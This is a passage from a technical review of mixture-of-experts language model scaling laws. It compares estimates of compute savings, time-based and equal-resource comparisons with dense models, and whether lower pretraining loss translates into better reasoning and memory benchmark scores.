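2. α = 1.23 − 1.674 = −0.444.
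3. The two granularity terms add up to −0.419 + 0.215 = −0.205, so the exponent is −0.649.
4. Leverage = 0.0476^−0.649 = 7.2.

Â is less than 1, so a more negative exponent means more leverage. The exponent becomes more negative as the budget grows, so experts are more valuable in larger runs under this formula. The next table keeps G at 12.

| Budget (their count) | 1 in 4 active | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 128 |
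|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 10²² | 2.4 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 11 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 | 4.8 | 11 | 20 |

The constant 0.0163 makes the gain from sparsity level off. At 10²² FLOPs, leverage cannot exceed about 14 however many idle experts the model has. Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to measurements with a leverage below 6, and it predicted the higher ones well. All their budgets were between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

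### Testing the prediction at a trillion tokens

To test the extrapolation, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE called Ling-mini-beta and a dense model on the same trillion tokens.

| | Ling-mini-beta | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Width and blocks | 2,048 and 20 | 4,096 and 28 |
| Experts per layer | 384, of which 12 run, plus 1 shared | – |
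| FLOPs, as 6 × N_act × D | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Average score on the task suite | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The dense model learned faster at first. Over the last 100 billion tokens, the two losses were within about 0.01 nats of each other, and the MoE had used 7.1 times less compute. The paper is inconsistent about which model finished with the lower loss. According to its introduction, the MoE did, but according to its discussion of the training curves, the MoE nearly matched the dense model. Under the joint law, a difference of 0.01 nats at this point corresponds to about 15% of the dense model's compute, so the leverage could be closer to 6 or 8 than to 7.

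The formula gives 7.1 for the dense model's budget and 5.9 for the MoE's, which is close either way. But the test does not quite match the definition of leverage, because neither model had the best split for its budget. According to Tian and colleagues' allocation formulas, the best dense model for this budget has about 31 billion parameters and trains on 200 billion tokens. The MoE was also several times smaller than its best size. The test therefore compares two overtrained models, though many released models are overtrained too.

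### Why published savings range from 3 to 20 times

The joint law predicts about a threefold saving from 32 experts at a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. Krajewski and colleagues estimate a 20-fold saving at a smaller budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. Four differences between the studies account for the gap, and some of them can be roughly quantified.

The joint law's saving grows with every doubling of experts, and the runs behind it stopped at 32 experts, whereas Krajewski and colleagues stored 64 times as many expert parameters as they used for each token. By Tian and colleagues' formula, moving from 1 in 32 to 1 in 64 increases the saving by only a factor of 1.2 at this budget, so sparsity explains a small part of the gap.

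The joint law was fitted using experts three times as wide as the model. Tian and colleagues' formula, set to the same budget and activation ratio, gives a leverage of 3.7 for experts as wide as the model and 5.1 for experts a sixth as wide. Their formula gives wider experts less leverage, and the joint law's experts are wider than any they tried, so its lower figure makes sense.

Tian and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget, separately for dense models and MoEs. They point out that Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, which can exaggerate the compute saved by MoEs if those settings suited the dense models badly. For an MoE like the one Krajewski and colleagues recommend at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a leverage of 5, while Krajewski and colleagues' published constants give 22. Both estimates use the same expert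 size and sparsity, so most of the fourfold difference must come from the dense baseline or the fit.

Small errors in the fitted constants can greatly change the estimated compute saving from mixture-of-experts models, because loss falls very slowly with compute. Under Krajewski and colleagues' dense law, a 1% error in the loss above the floor changes the compute needed by about 17%. If the law overestimated the dense model's loss by 0.1 of the 2.0 nats above the floor, the saving would fall from 22 times to 10 times.

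The dense law could easily be wrong by that much, because it extrapolates from models of at most 85 million parameters to one of about 4 billion. The joint law, whose dense runs went up to 2.7 billion parameters, predicts a lead of 0.13 nats for an MoE with 1 billion active parameters after 29 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues' laws predict 0.45 nats at the same active size and token count. Smaller experts account for about 0.1 of the difference, and the larger expert pool for a little more. The higher savings figures are therefore less trustworthy than the range of 3 to 7.

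### Whether dense scaling laws carry over

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, asked whether developers can use the familiar dense formula for MoEs. They trained dense models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters and MoEs with about 200 million to 3 billion active parameters, all on the same public text collection. Their formula is the Chinchilla law with a factor for the number of experts in the model term:

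L = c + a/(M^α × E^γ) + b/D^β

M is the compute per token, used in place of the parameter count. Fitted to MoEs with 200 million and 700 million active parameters, the formula then predicted the loss curve of a 1.5-billion-parameter MoE well.

This supports the Chinchilla form for a fixed number of experts, which Ludziejewski and colleagues also assume. It provides little evidence about changing that number, because all the MoEs had eight experts, so E^γ is a constant that cannot be estimated separately from the coefficient a. Zoubeirou a Mayaki also gives theoretical support for the form, deriving the same exponents for MoEs as for dense networks, provided that size is measured in active parameters.

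Wang and colleagues' constants can also be used to calculate how the best model size grows with the training budget C. It grows as C raised to the exponents below, which for the joint law follow from the constants for one and eight experts.

| Study | Dense | MoE | MoE design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.507 | 0.590 | 8 experts |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 0.520 | 0.582 | 8 experts |
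| Tian and colleagues | 0.542 | 0.510 | 4 of 64 experts active, plus 1 shared |

With ten times the budget, Wang and colleagues would make an MoE 3.9 times larger and train it on 2.6 times as much text. They would increase both about 3.2 times for a dense model. The joint law gives almost the same exponents for eight experts, which is encouraging because the two groups used different text. Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their MoEs were sparser, but the joint law's exponent for model size rises further with more experts, so sparsity does not explain the conflict.

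Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize model size when training MoEs. The exponents support this advice only for deciding how to use extra budget, because at 10²¹ FLOPs the best MoE still has fewer active parameters than the best dense model.

Wang and colleagues also report that MoEs use data 16.37% more efficiently. They do not derive this number, but it equals the relative difference between their two size exponents (0.590/0.507 = 1.1637). If it comes from there, it describes how quickly the best model size grows, not a saving in tokens or compute.

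Their results on training settings are harder to reconcile with other work. They found that, at the same loss, MoEs do best with smaller batches and higher learning rates than dense models. Tian and colleagues, and later Ant Group's study of hyperparameters, found that MoEs do best with larger batches and slightly lower learning rates at large budgets. The conflict may arise partly because the first study compared models at equal loss and the others compared them at equal compute. The first study does not justify copying dense settings to an MoE.

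### Charging for time instead of FLOPs

Du and colleagues, at Apple, argued that earlier comparisons favoured MoEs in two ways. Counting FLOPs leaves out the time chips spend exchanging tokens between experts, and giving both models the same number of steps gives the slower MoE a larger real budget. They designed a test to favour dense models:

1. They picked a dense model and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio.
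2. They multiplied its number of steps by its measured time per step, which gave the time budget.
3. They built MoEs from smaller dense models by replacing every fourth feed-forward layer with 64 or 256 experts, two of which run on each token.
4. They trained each MoE on the same chips, with the same batch size, until the time ran out.

The table gives the results at three sizes. The English tasks column averages scores on tests of common sense, reading and question answering. It covers seven tasks at the smallest size and nine at the others, so its scores are comparable only within a size. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

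| Model | Active parameters | Seconds per step | Tokens | English tasks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.4 billion | 1.69 | 128 billion | 63.3 | – | – |
| MoE, 256 experts | 2.1 billion | 0.82 | 264 billion | 65.0 | – | – |
| MoE, 256 experts | 6.2 billion | 1.41 | 153 billion | 65.4 | – | – |
| Dense | 12.6 billion | 2.94 | 252 billion | 57.3 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| MoE, 256 experts | 5.3 billion | 1.50 | 494 billion | 60.6 | 29.5 | 12.1 |
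| MoE, 256 experts | 9.4 billion | 2.60 | 285 billion | 61.4 | 30.2 | 12.0 |
| Dense | 29.6 billion | 6.56 | 592 billion | 62.7 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| MoE, 64 experts | 7.5 billion | 1.85 | 2.1 trillion | 63.2 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

The MoEs outperformed the dense models at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, the two were nearly tied, with the MoE slightly ahead on two measures and behind on the third, but the MoE uses only a quarter of the dense model's FLOPs per generated token.

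The smallest MoE does a third of the dense model's arithmetic per token but takes nearly half as long per step, so it trained on 264 billion tokens under the time budget instead of the roughly 390 billion that a FLOPs budget would have allowed. This gap between arithmetic and time is much smaller than Sarkar and colleagues estimated for sparse models with narrow experts. Du and colleagues' experts were wide and appeared in only a quarter of the layers, and a careful layout on Google's TPU chips kept the slowdown from adding experts mostly below 20%.

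The test does not account for memory. The smallest MoE with 64 experts stores 23.8 billion parameters, and the 256-expert version in the table would store about 90 billion by the same proportions, while the dense model it is compared with stores 6.4 billion. Increasing the number of experts from 16 to 64 to 256 raised the score from 62.5 to 63.7 to 65.0 with almost no change in time per step, so most of the advantage depends on the extra memory.

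### Equal parameters, compute and text

Li, Lo and colleagues accounted for memory, compute and training text together. They first searched for a good MoE design by varying the placement of dense layers, the number of active experts and the proportions of the network, and they also adjusted the shape of the dense models. Then they compared their 2-billion-parameter MoEs with a dense model of the same size and training budget.

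MoEs with an active share between about 15% and 48% beat the dense model. The best, at about 20%, had a loss 0.0064 bits per character lower, which is very roughly 0.02 nats per token. Because MoEs usually run at a lower MFU, Li, Lo and colleagues also trained a dense model with 1.8 times the compute, which beat the best MoE by 0.0049 bits per character. Interpolating between the two dense models, the MoE's leverage is about 1.4, far below that found in studies that let total parameters vary.

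The MoE needed 4.6 times as many tokens to use up the same compute. To keep the text the same as well, Li, Lo and colleagues trained MoEs of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters repeatedly on the text that the dense model saw once. The MoEs made 1.7 to 8.3 passes over it, with sparser models making more. Their loss was slightly higher than with fresh text, but the MoEs near the best active share still beat the dense model. For the 7-billion-parameter models, more than two passes always gave a worse loss than fresh text.

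Repeated text looks worse when models are compared on task scores rather than loss. Li, Lo and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter MoEs, one trained on fresh text and one on repeated text, with a dense model that had 1.9 times their compute. The MoE trained on fresh text beat the dense model on 12 of the 16 tests in their table, while the one trained on repeated text beat it on 4 and lost on 11. The MoE trained on repeated text scored 24.6% on MMLU, about the 25% expected from random guessing, compared with 32.9% for the one trained on fresh text, although their losses were nearly the same.

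These scores are low for every model, so individual differences mean little. The dense model also had nearly twice the compute, and the published table has no task scores for a dense model with the same compute as the MoE, which a claim about strictly equal resources would need. With fully equal resources, there is good evidence that an MoE reaches lower loss but little evidence that it scores better on tasks.

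### Whether the lowest loss means the best scores

All the allocation rules minimise loss, which is useful only if a lower loss makes a model better at what people want from it. Abnar and colleagues checked this by testing their models with a few worked examples in the prompt. On tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, error closely followed pretraining loss, regardless of sparsity. But on CoQA and SQuAD, which test reading comprehension with questions about a passage, sparser models did worse than denser models with the same loss.

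Abnar and colleagues suggest that the sparser model does worse because it does less computation on each token, but they did not test this. In a separate experiment, MoEs gained more than dense models of similar active size when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model use more computation on each answer. A comparison at equal loss also leaves out the MoE's main advantage, which is that the sparser model reached that loss with fewer FLOPs. A developer could use the saved FLOPs to lower its loss further.

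Ling-mini-beta is a counterexample on a different reading test, RACE, which is a set of school reading exams. It scored higher than the dense model on both parts (75.6 against 73.4, and 67.6 against 65.0), although its loss was nearly the same and it did about a seventh of the computation per token. It also scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 against 23.7), but 12 points lower on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an MoE with 3 billion active parameters beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model on four benchmarks but trailed it by nine points on MATH401, which tests arithmetic. Each comparison used one pair of models, so these results show only that the pattern varies between tasks.

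Nakamura and colleagues studied the question more systematically by training 16-block models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of active experts (2 to 16). Because the training text was fixed, models with the same number of active parameters also used the same number of FLOPs. The team measured memory with TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likely ending of a passage. They measured reasoning with GSM8K and a harder variant, GSM-Plus.

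Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss throughout. Scores on the two memory tests rose with it. Scores on the mathematics tests rose and then fell, even while the pretraining loss kept improving. Three patterns stood out:

- Among models with few active parameters, sparser ones did better on mathematics. Among models with many, denser ones did.
- At the same pretraining loss, models that ran more experts per token did better on mathematics.
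- Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per *total* parameter. Memory scores kept improving below that ratio.

With 125 billion tokens, the peak corresponds to about 6 billion total parameters, or around 60 experts per layer in a model of width 1,024. With 256 experts per layer, a model of that width has 26 billion parameters and fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter, and each expert is trained on a smaller share of the text. Nakamura and colleagues think reasoning needs both more computation per token and more training per parameter, while facts mostly need storage space. They found the same shift towards denser models on two programming benchmarks after training on mostly Python code.

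They then tried to remove the effect after pretraining. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, first on GSM8K's training problems and then on a separate mathematics set, raised scores but left the rise and fall in place. Having each model answer every question 128 times and taking the most common answer had the same result. Taking more samples softened the decline for models with eight active experts but worsened it for those with two. Running more experts only when answering did not help.

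The finding that the pattern persists after reinforcement learning is less certain than the rest. The pretraining text contained GSM8K's training problems and synthetic copies of them, so Nakamura and colleagues removed these and repeated the experiment. The pattern was the same before reinforcement learning but changed somewhat after it, and they left the change for later study. They also used one peak learning rate for all the main models and tested other rates only in models with 16 experts, so the sparsest models may have been less well tuned than the others. They expect the best design to become sparser with more text, even for reasoning.

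If the figure of 20 tokens per total parameter holds at larger scale, it conflicts with the advice to minimise loss. The joint law's best 32-expert model at 10²¹ FLOPs trains on about one token per total parameter. Requiring 20 would shrink the model from 2.85 billion to 0.68 billion active parameters and from 59 billion to 12 billion in total. The predicted loss would rise from 2.249 to 2.285, equivalent to losing a third of the budget, but would still be lower than the best dense model's 2.350. The smaller model would train on 360 tokens per active parameter, well beyond the range of the fit. It would also do much less computation per token, and the other half of Nakamura and colleagues' findings counts against that. A developer who cares about reasoning would therefore probably store fewer experts and run a larger share of them.

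Large released models are much closer to 20 tokens per parameter than the joint law's optimum is. The five largest with published token counts, from Trinity Large at 400 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion, trained on between 12 and 43 tokens per total parameter. None of their developers cites reasoning scores as the reason for that ratio, and memory limits and serving costs would also push them toward it.
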